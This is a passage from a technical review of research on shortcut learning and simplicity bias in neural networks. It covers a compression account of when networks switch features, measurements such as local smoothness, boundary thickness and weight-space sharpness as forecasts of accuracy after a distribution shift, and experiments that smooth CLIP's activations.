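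Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained only a small network with 100 hidden units on those numbers. They used the small network's weights to identify the few directions it seemed to use. They then combined one image's components along those directions with another image's remaining components.

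| Dataset | Directions used | Accuracy | Everything else swapped | Used directions swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

(Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. Waterbirds has about three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so even randomly shuffled answers are right more than half the time.)

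A few directions determined nearly all the answers, although a second network trained without those directions was also quite accurate. The small networks therefore did not use all the useful information. But any two-class classifier with a flat boundary depends on only one direction, so the two-class results show little more than that the boundary was nearly flat in the space of the 2,048 numbers. They also don't show whether the three directions for Waterbirds encode the bird or the background.

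### Shortcuts without a difference in simplicity

A shortcut doesn't have to be simpler than the reliable feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks, for which every feature is equally simple. They suppose that the training data fall into groups and that the centres of the groups lie in perpendicular directions from the origin. If a group contains a fraction $\pi$ of the examples, its centre is at distance $m$, and the examples scatter around their centres with variance $s^2$, the trained network gives that group's direction a weight of size

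$$w = \frac{\pi m}{s^2 + \pi m^2}$$

As an invented example, take $m = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.5$. A group with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and a group with 5% gets 0.09. Without scatter, both would get 1. If the large groups are the birds on their usual backgrounds, the network mostly learns what those birds have in common, including the background.

In experiments on real images, Lim and colleagues found that shortcut features predicted the label less well than the intended features but were more "available", meaning that they matched the patterns the network learns fastest. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise finds that availability can outweigh predictive power. In its theory, a ReLU network with one hidden layer is biased toward available features but a linear network is not, so Lim and colleagues' result for linear networks depends on how they set up their groups.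 A feature can be available because it is simple, large or frequent in the data.

### How exceptions weaken a shortcut

In most of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple feature predicted every training label correctly. But real shortcuts have exceptions, such as the few waterbirds shown on land.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs made of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number predicts it alone. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. They prove that a one-hidden-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network then keeps relying on the shortcut for as long as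 it would have needed to learn the correct rule without it. As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the exceptions.

The shortcut blocks further learning because confident, correct answers produce almost no training signal. That leaves only the exceptions to drive learning, and there are too few of them. When exceptions are more common, the network's confidence in the shortcut stops growing at a probability of about $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. If a fifth are exceptions, the limit is around 80%. The remaining errors can then push the network towards the correct rule. In simulations with $d = 100$ and enough exceptions, several units learned that rule after about 500 steps, although others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof for the case of rare exceptions,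 but only simulations and a simplified model for the case of more common ones.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the complexity of the spurious feature. The network took longer to learn the correct rule when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With an unlimited supply of new examples, it eventually learned the correct rule perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay lowered accuracy, so the harm from a simple spurious feature can depend on how much data the network gets.

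### The price of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this dependence into a formula. Imagine two people who both have the same $N$ training images. Only one of them has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule that assigns a probability to each possible label, and then use the rule to encode the actual labels. A label that the rule considered 50% likely costs 1 bit, one it considered 90% likely costs 0.15 bits, and one it considered 10% likely costs 3.3 bits. If $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, the total is

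$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Even the true probabilities leave some uncertainty about the labels, and this part of the cost is the same whatever rule she sends. Any other rule costs some extra bits per example on average, written $D(p)$. To compare rules, it is therefore enough to compare

$$C(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

This is a fixed price plus a running cost. A simple rule has a low fixed price, and an accurate one has a low running cost. If rule $q$ is more complex than rule $p$ but more accurate, $q$ becomes cheaper once

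$$N > \frac{L(q) - L(p)}{D(p) - D(q)}$$

Suppose the images are tissue slides from several hospitals. A spurious rule classifies a slide by its overall tint, and a robust rule uses the shape of the cells. A third rule uses small scanner marks to identify the hospital, then combines the tint and cell shape with what is typical there. This environment-reading rule is the most accurate on the training hospitals, but it can fail at a new one. The numbers below are invented.

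| Rule | Bits to describe | Extra bits per example | Cost at 1,000 examples | At 10,000 | At 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | 100 | 0.3 | **400** | 3,100 | 300,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **1,500** | 51,000 |
| Environment-reading | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | **20,000** |

The robust rule overtakes the spurious one at

$$N_{\min} = \frac{1{,}000 - 100}{0.3 - 0.05} = 3{,}600$$

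and loses to the environment-reading rule at

$$N_{\max} = \frac{20{,}000 - 1{,}000}{0.05 - 0} = 380{,}000$$

A learner that prefers simple rules chooses the robust rule when it has between 3,600 and 380,000 examples. With fewer, it chooses the shortcut. Above that range it begins to exploit the scanner marks, so more data of the same kind would eventually make the classifier worse at new hospitals.

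Such a range doesn't always exist. If the environment-reading rule took fewer than 1,180 bits to describe, the robust rule would never give the shortest total description. Collecting data from more varied hospitals could widen the range at the lower end. If a tint's relation to the label varies between hospitals, it predicts the label less well, so the spurious rule needs more bits per example.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

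Neural networks don't explicitly minimize this quantity, so Marty and colleagues tested whether they behave as if they did. The networks had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each digit was red or green, and the relation between colour and label was opposite in two artificial environments. Some images also had a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels, and each environment had its own set of random watermark patterns.

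In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no useful watermarks. Colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. In the second, the environments were equally common, so colour was useless by itself. Shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, because the researchers flipped 15% of the labels. But a network that memorized all 100 watermark patterns could identify which environment an image came from and then predict the label from the colour without error.

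To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues isolated one feature by shuffling all the others, and trained networks on larger and larger amounts of this data. Each network predicted the labels in the next block of examples. They added up how much worse these predictions were than those of the final network:

$$L(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\text{loss on example } i - \text{loss of the final network on example } i\right]$$

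If the excess averaged 0.5 bits per example over the first 1,000 examples and then vanished, it would total 500 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The loss that remains after learning is easier to measure, using held-out images from the original mixture.

Separately, they trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with all the features present. They shuffled one feature at a time in the test images, measured how far accuracy dropped, and recorded the dataset size at which one feature became more important than another. In the first scenario, networks trained on less data relied more on colour, and those trained on more data relied more on shape. In the second, the change was from shape to watermarks.

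The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations tested and were also close in absolute terms. Noisier colours made the networks switch to shape sooner, and larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. The networks switched more gradually than the formula implies, because a real network can use part of one feature and part of another.

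This is a strong result for a quantitative theory of shortcuts, but the prediction relies on description lengths obtained by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature in isolation predicts which one it will use when they compete, but not that the shape of the decision boundary predicts this.

The method also requires a list of the competing features and a way to shuffle each one. That's easy when researchers have added the colours and watermarks themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the ways slides from two hospitals differ. Marty and colleagues used small fully connected networks with two hidden layers, partly because the estimates require training so many networks from scratch. Their theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. Large image networks plausibly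 also have a range of dataset sizes that favours the robust rule, but this is still a hypothesis.

Shah and colleagues' unreliable linear feature would make a good further test of the formula. Relying on it takes about 0.1 extra bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. According to the formula, the networks should have kept relying on it only if a seven-band rule took over 4,000 bits more to learn than the linear one. The same procedure could measure that difference.

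### When the simpler rule is the robust one

Comparing optimizers gives some evidence that a simplicity bias can also help after a shift. Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales each update so that the model learns all patterns at the same rate. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared the two on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position revealed the digit.

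When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer, and its peak accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher than Muon's. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, so the same bias helped or hurt depending on the pixel's intensity. A single pixel is simpler than a handwritten digit by most measures, yet SGD favoured the digit while the pixel was faint, so "simplicity bias" in this experiment means learning the dominant feature first.

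Another of their experiments tests something closer to simplicity in the ordinary sense. A network had to map four symbols to four outputs. The symbols came from seven sources, each with its own code, and the answers went to seven destinations. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. A network could memorize each combination separately or learn one mapping that all of them shared. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network learned the shared mapping and gave correct answers for the other 35 combinations. The Muon network memorized the 14 combinations in its training data.

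Simplicity helps under a distribution shift when the robust rule is simpler than its rivals, and it hurts when a spurious rule is simpler and fits the training data nearly as well. How simple each rule is depends on the particular network, and can change with pretraining or with design choices such as learned activation functions. Making a Waterbirds classifier simpler would probably make it rely more on the background. The same change might help a tumour classifier that has enough data to pick up scanner marks, if cell shape is easier to learn than the marks.

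## Measurements that forecast accuracy after a shift

Marty and colleagues' method is hard to apply to real data, where the competing features are unknown, so other researchers have tried a less ambitious approach. They measure one property of many trained models and check whether the models with better scores are also more accurate on data from a new source. Such a study can't show that the property causes the accuracy, but a reliable forecast would still help a hospital choose between ten tumour classifiers.

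### The baseline to beat

The hospital already has one predictor, each classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues describe how, for many models and datasets, the models lie close to a straight line when accuracy after a shift is plotted against accuracy on ordinary test data, on suitably stretched axes. Researchers call a model above the line "effectively robust". For example, if the line predicts 70% accuracy after the shift for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, but the model reaches 76%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

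Because of this line, anything that correlates with ordinary accuracy will also tend to correlate with accuracy after a shift. A smoothness score could have a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy after a shift and still add nothing to what the hospital knows from ordinary accuracy. To be useful, the score has to predict accuracy after a shift better than ordinary accuracy does, identify the models that lie off the line, or work for a new source whose line nobody knows.

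The choice of models also affects the correlation between smoothness and accuracy. If the models differ only in learning rate, and the learning rate affects both smoothness and accuracy, the two will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Pooling models from different architectures can also reverse a trend. Smoother networks might be more accurate within each of two architectures, while the architecture with the smoother networks is less accurate overall. A fair test therefore needs several shifts and many models that differ in many ways.

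Two statistics come up repeatedly below. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that a measurement ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so a $\tau$ of 0.75 means it ranks 87.5% of pairs correctly. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

### Local smoothness

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, take a test input, make ten slightly altered copies, and classify each copy. The input's smoothness is the share of copies that get the most common label:

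$$\mu(f, x) = \max_j \; (\text{share of copies that } f \text{ assigns to class } j)$$

If the model labels seven of the ten copies of a photograph "cat", the photograph's smoothness is 0.7. The model's score is the average smoothness over the test set. The calculation works on unlabelled data from a new source and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

A score below 1 means that the decision boundary passes between the copies. Local smoothness therefore resembles margin more than curvature, because it measures whether the boundary stays away from natural variations of an input, not how much the boundary bends.

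The study used 3,222 models, which differed in depth, width, batch size, dropout and other settings. About 92% classified text. Some of these predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews, and others predicted whether one sentence follows from another. The domains were ten product categories for the reviews and ten genres for the sentence pairs. The image models classified digits or small photographs from several collections. Ng and colleagues made the copies of images by applying random combinations of standard edits, by erasing patches, or by flipping and cropping. For text, they used methods such as replacing words or translating a sentence into another language and back.

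The main competing method was ATC, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled data from the training source so that the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on that data. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of predictions above the same threshold. The table gives $\tau$ for models trained on one domain and tested on another, averaged over all pairs of domains.

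| Task and model | Smoothness, best copies | Smoothness, worst copies | ATC, better version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Reviews, small convolutional network | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Sentence pairs, small convolutional network | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

RoBERTa is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. With well-chosen copies, smoothness ranked the models better than ATC in every row. Measures based on the size of the weights had correlations near zero or negative.

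The image results depended heavily on how Ng and colleagues made the copies. Random combinations of edits worked well, but flips and crops gave a $\tau$ of only about 0.2, as did erased patches. One copy per input worked nearly as well as 100. Larger edits improved the forecast up to a point and then made it worse.

Label noise could explain some of the correlation, but not all of it. Ng and colleagues trained some models with randomly changed labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies, and they say this also makes a model less smooth. Three of the four groups of text models included label noise. The fourth, the convolutional networks for reviews, had none and still had a $\tau$ of 0.68, and it made up half of the whole study. The image models had no label noise either.

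More seriously, the comparison omits ordinary accuracy. Within the training domain, smoothness correlated with accuracy about as strongly as it did across domains, with a $\tau$ between 0.63 and 0.84 for the best copies. Smoothness may therefore mostly identify models that are better everywhere, and the hospital could find those with an ordinary test set.

Ng and colleagues also used smoothness to predict the actual accuracy after a shift. For images, the predictions were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for ATC. Unlike ATC, however, their method needs labelled data from the new domain, because they fitted the conversion from smoothness to accuracy on other models' results there.

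A harder test used reviews of medicines and sentence pairs based on clinical notes. On the medicine reviews, smoothness ranked the RoBERTa models almost as well as before, with a $\tau$ of 0.82 across training domains, while the $\tau$ for both versions of ATC fell from about 0.7 to 0.44 or less. The forecasts were weakest on the clinical notes, where a hospital might need them most. The best $\tau$ there was 0.54 for RoBERTa and 0.25 for the convolutional networks.

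Local smoothness also misses any shortcut that the edited copies leave intact. A Waterbirds classifier that relies only on the background would give all ten copies of a photograph the same label, as long as the edits left the background recognizable. It would get a nearly perfect smoothness score and still misclassify every waterbird on land.

In the final version, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2023), Ng, Hulkund and colleagues renamed the measure and reported a strong correlation for over 4,600 models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites neighbourhood invariance as working on new data where other methods fail. It suggests that a model that ignores local transformations effectively has fewer input dimensions and so can be less complex.

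Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested a similar idea on 150 ImageNet models. They rotated each image or removed its colour, and compared the two predictions. If both versions get the same label, with confidences $p$ and $p'$, the image's "effective invariance" is

$$\sqrt{p \cdot p'}$$

and otherwise it is 0. An image that the model classifies as a cat with confidence 0.9 before rotation and 0.4 after it scores 0.6.

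Effective invariance correlated with accuracy on all eight test sets, which included sketches, artworks and heavily blurred photographs. When invariance was measured with rotation, the correlation was above 0.91 on most of the sets. On the two hardest sets it was above 0.88, but much of that correlation came from the gap between models pretrained on very large datasets and the other models, which were clustered at low accuracy. A larger training set may have improved both invariance and accuracy.

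The correlation with accuracy again depended on the exact measure. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities. It correlated strongly with accuracy on one of four test sets, but its correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13 on the other three. Effective invariance had a correlation of at least 0.91 on all four.

Deng and colleagues also looked at single models and found that a model's effective invariance on different shifted datasets closely followed its accuracy on them. Accuracy on unshifted data can't predict these differences, because it is the same for every shifted dataset. This finding is the best evidence that invariance provides information that accuracy on unshifted data doesn't.

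### Boundary thickness

In 2020, Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed measuring how gradually a network changes its mind. They take a training image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class $i$, and alter it by an attack until the network assigns it to class $j$. Along the straight line between the original and the altered image $x_s$, they track the gap $g$ between the probabilities of the two classes. The thickness is the average length of the part of this line on which $g$ lies between two chosen values:

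$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert x_r - x_s \rVert \times (\text{share of the line with } \alpha < g < \beta)\,\big]$$

They mostly used $\alpha = 0$, which is the decision boundary, and $\beta = 0.75$, where one class leads by 75 percentage points.

Two networks can have the same margins but different thicknesses. For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$ and a sigmoid output, the thickness with these values is $1.95 / \lVert w \rVert$. Multiplying weights of length 1 by ten leaves the boundary unchanged but reduces the thickness from 1.95 to 0.195.

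These two classifiers also agree on the label of every input, so they are equally accurate on any dataset. Thickness therefore can't by itself make a network's predictions more accurate. It can still be a useful sign of how training went, because a training method that makes the probabilities change gradually may also move the boundary.

Yang and colleagues compared thickness with margins in ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and amounts of regularization. Networks with thicker boundaries were more accurate on attacked test images. The average margin, estimated along the direction of an attack, did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. The smallest margin did not separate them either, because every network had some images almost on its boundary.

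They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, with weight decay, and with mixup, then tested them on images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". In every architecture, mixup gave the thickest boundary and the highest accuracy on corrupted images, while training without weight decay gave the thinnest boundary and the lowest accuracy.

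This comparison covers only three training methods, so it is a weak test of a predictor. Still, accuracy on unmodified images might have ranked two of them in the wrong order. In a separate experiment with the same three methods, it was 94.3% with weight decay and 93.8% with mixup. Lowering the learning rate during training usually improves test accuracy, but boundary thickness fell whenever this happened, so a network with a thicker boundary isn't always better.

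Mixup thickens the boundary because it trains the network to change its probabilities at a steady rate between two images. Suppose $g$ runs from 1 to −1 along a line of length 1. At a steady rate, every interval of $g$ that is 0.5 wide takes up a quarter of the line. If $g$ changed faster in one place, some interval of that width would take up less than a quarter. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that mixup maximizes the thickness of the thinnest interval of a given width.

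They then designed "noisy mixup", which also blends images with pure noise and gives the noise its own class. Compared with ordinary mixup, it thickened the boundary and raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 78.5% to 83.6%, although accuracy on unmodified images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose 1.2 points on corrupted images and fell 6.1 points on unmodified ones. Several of the corruptions are types of noise, so training on noise may have helped for reasons unrelated to thickness.

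### Models above the line

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared their predictors with ordinary accuracy, focusing on models that do better after a shift than their ordinary accuracy would usually predict. On ImageNet, they tested 33 versions of CLIP and 33 other models. They also tested small CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights removed.

Several of the measurements track a network's predictions along a path of 100 images that leads from one photograph towards another. They measure how much of the variation in the predictions consists of rapid changes, a quantity related to total variation. The simplest paths blend the pixels. Others use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which fixes its position). The phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. One type of path gradually replaces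 the amplitudes of the first image with those of the second, and another replaces the phases.

The table shows $R^2$ for three of the predictors. The first number in each cell is for the CLIP models and the second is for the others.

| Shifted test set | Ordinary accuracy | Rapid changes along phase paths | Rapid changes between images of different classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
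| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 0.48 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.78 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.78 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.33 | 0.23 / 0.77 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.29 |

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy after the shift almost perfectly for non-CLIP models on two of the five test sets, but it was a much weaker predictor for CLIP models on four of the five. On those four, sensitivity to phase was the better predictor for CLIP models, and the less sensitive ones were more accurate. Among the other models, those more sensitive to phase were more accurate, so no single frequency profile characterized the models that did well.

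The strong result for CLIP also rests on fewer than 33 independent models. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made the models from only three pairs of networks, each a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy, by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions. Many properties of a network change gradually with these proportions, as does its accuracy, so many of them would correlate with accuracy.

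The last column of the table conflicts with the idea that smoother is better. Models whose predictions changed more rapidly between images of different classes tended to be more accurate after the shift, while rapid change between images of the same class tended to go with lower accuracy. This makes sense, since a good classifier's predictions should stay stable within a class and change sharply between classes. Averaging over both kinds of path could hide this pattern.

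They also measured the Jacobian norm, which is how fast a network's outputs change with small changes to the pixels in any direction. For the models other than CLIP, its $R^2$ was at most 0.01 on all five test sets. It did better for CLIP and for some of the CIFAR-10 networks. Local smoothness may work better because it covers only realistic changes to an input.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary accuracy better predicted accuracy on corrupted images when the training images matched the corruption. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained the networks on unmodified images, ordinary accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.23 for predicting accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, and the slope was negative. When they added Gaussian noise to the training images, the $R^2$ was 0.94 and the slope was positive. They conclude that no known measurement, including ordinary accuracy, is consistently the best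 predictor.

### Sharpness in weight space

The measurements so far change a network's inputs and keep its weights fixed. Weight-space sharpness does the reverse. It is the amount by which the training loss $L$ can rise when the weights $w$ change slightly:

$$S(w) = \max_{\delta \text{ small}} L(w + \delta) - L(w)$$

Researchers call a solution flat if the loss barely rises when the model's weights change slightly. A solution can be flat in this sense without having a flat decision boundary, and vice versa.

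Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, argue that a flat solution is not guaranteed to keep a low loss on new data. The usual argument for flat solutions assumes that new data moves the whole loss surface slightly sideways, so a network at the bottom of a wide valley still has a low loss. They object that new data might change the height of the surface in some places instead, and a flat solution could then have a higher loss than a sharp one.

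They do find a connection between sharpness and smoothness in the inputs. A network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, so a small change to $x$ has the same effect as some small change to $W$. If the output hardly responds to changes in the weights, it can't respond much to changes in the input. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly under a squared loss, the relation is

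$$\text{average of } \lVert \nabla_x f \rVert^2 \le \frac{\lVert W \rVert^2}{\min_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2} \times \text{sharpness}$$

where sharpness is the sum of the loss's curvatures over all the weights. The bound applies at the training inputs and depends on the size of $W$, so the flatter of two networks isn't necessarily the smoother one.

Sharpness can also change while the network's function stays the same. For example, a model that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$ gives the same outputs with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, but the second pair is about 50 times as sharp, because the sum of the curvatures is proportional to $u^2 + v^2$. Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by limiting the change in each weight to a fixed fraction of that weight.

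*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in several large groups of networks, mostly allowing each weight to change by a fraction of a percent. Among 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, sharpness had either no clear relation to error or a negative one, with the flattest networks tending to make the most errors.

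The result was clearer for 72 versions of a CLIP model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the sharper models consistently made fewer errors. The learning rate probably explains this. A high learning rate led to flatter solutions but also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. Sharpness may therefore have only indicated how much of CLIP's earlier learning survived.

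Andriushchenko and colleagues also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs with different random seeds. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their accuracy varied widely on HANS, a test set on which simple word-matching rules often give the wrong answer. They came from a set of 100 copies whose accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. A second measurement would be most valuable in a case like this, because ordinary accuracy can't distinguish the models. But the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04.

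A comparison closer to earlier studies used 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks made fewer errors on ordinary test images. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. The trend was even less clear for corrupted images.

Theory also gives no general reason to prefer flat solutions, even without a shift. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied LaBonte and Muthukumar's task without the shortcut, so the label depends only on whether the first two numbers differ. They proved that for one type of two-layer network, all the flattest solutions generalize well given enough training data. But after adding an adjustable constant to each hidden unit,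 they found that one of the flattest solutions memorizes the training examples and gets every unseen input wrong.

### Tight boundaries and sharp solutions

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, studied how sharpness relates to the decision boundary. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles, narrowing the gap between the circles in steps and training 100 networks from different random starts at each step. All of the networks classified every training and test point correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. A sharp solution can therefore generalize perfectly, although earlier work had linked sharpness to memorization.

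Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of a tighter and more complex boundary. The boundary does become tighter, but its shape need not become more complex. If the outer circle has radius 1 and the inner circle is a single point, the ideal boundary is a circle of radius 0.5, with curvature 2. If the inner circle has radius 0.9, the ideal boundary has radius 0.95 and curvature 1.05. So sharpness rose as the largest possible margin shrank from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the curvature of the ideal boundary fell.

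They also trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different regularizers, using ten random seeds for each. One regularizer was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. The table gives the Fisher-Rao norm, one of their three measures of sharpness.

| Training | Fisher-Rao norm | Accuracy, unmodified images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
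| No regularizer | 0.03 | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Weight decay | 0.07 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| SAM | 0.11 | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Weight decay and SAM | 0.13 | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| Augmentation | 3.94 | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Augmentation and SAM | 5.57 | 90.8% | 71.4% |

The sharper networks were more accurate on corrupted images, which contradicts the simple view that flatter solutions are better. However, the six training methods rank in the same order by sharpness as by accuracy on unmodified images, so these results don't show that sharpness improves on a forecast made from that accuracy alone.

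Some of the difference in sharpness may also come from how closely the networks fitted their training data. The unregularized networks classified nearly all of it correctly, while those with augmentation and SAM reached about 98%. Chen and colleagues point out that under the usual classification loss, a very confident network with large weights can look flat even if it generalizes poorly. Once the training loss is almost zero, small changes to the weights hardly raise that loss, wherever the decision boundary lies.

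### The predictors side by side

| Predictor | Inputs it uses | Models and shift | Relation to accuracy after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary accuracy | test data from the training source | ImageNet models other than CLIP, five shifts | positive, $R^2$ from 0.18 to 1.00 |
| Local smoothness | data from the new source | text and image models, over 100 pairs of domains | positive, $\tau$ from 0.58 to 0.83 with the best copies |
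| Effective invariance | data from the new source | 150 ImageNet models, seven shifts | positive, correlation of at least 0.84 |
| Boundary thickness | training data | CIFAR-10 networks, corruptions | positive across three training methods |
| Phase sensitivity | test data from the training source | ImageNet models, five shifts | negative for CLIP ($R^2$ from 0.71 to 0.97), positive for others (0.26 to 0.48) |
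| Weight-space sharpness | training data | fine-tuned CLIP, three shifts | positive |
| Weight-space sharpness | training data | fine-tuned BERT, HANS | close to zero |
| Weight-space sharpness | training data | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, corruptions | positive across six training methods |

Local smoothness and effective invariance have predicted accuracy after a shift most consistently. Both require unlabelled data from the new source, so a hospital could calculate either one as soon as it had some slides from a new site. Neither would help a developer who has to decide whether a classifier is safe to use at new sites before any data from them exist.

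## Experiments that make a model simpler or more complex

Learning what would happen if a hospital made its classifier smoother requires changing a model's simplicity and then measuring each kind of robustness again. The measurements above cannot show the effect of such a change.

### Smoother activations in CLIP

Chang and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this sort, on three versions of CLIP. In two of them, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, they replaced every ReLU in the image network with an adjustable function that Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, had designed:

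$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta x}{1-\beta}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)\log\left(1 + e^{x/(1-\beta)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With $\beta = 1$ this is ReLU, and lower values round off its corner. The function bends most sharply at $x = 0$, where its second derivative is $(1+2\beta)/(8(1-\beta))$. That is infinite for ReLU, 3.5 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 1 for $\beta = 0.7$. (Hu and Balestriero's paper describes the network as entirely linear at $\beta = 0$, but by this formula a second derivative of 1/8 remains. Their experiments stay at 0.5 or above, so it doesn't matter in practice.)

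The third version is a vision transformer, for which this function is unsuitable. Its LayerNorm layers standardize the network's internal values and then multiply them by learned weights. Chang and colleagues multiplied those weights by an extra factor before fine-tuning. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 0.9 raised the network's ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity from 2.64 to 3.31, so by their measure the network became simpler.

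Smoothing the fine-tuned ResNet-50 by lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.6 mostly reduced its sensitivity to fine detail. Sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while sensitivity to low frequencies fell only from 3.28 to 3.22.

CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify images without fine-tuning (zero-shot classification). Chang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with each ResNet and reported the best value of $\beta$ for each case. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.4% to 73.5%. ResNet-101's accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node patches with and without tumour, rose from 56.1% to 61.5%, though guessing gives about 50%. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, accuracy rose by less than 1 percentage point or not at all. Accuracy could not fall in any comparison, because the original ReLU was one of the options.

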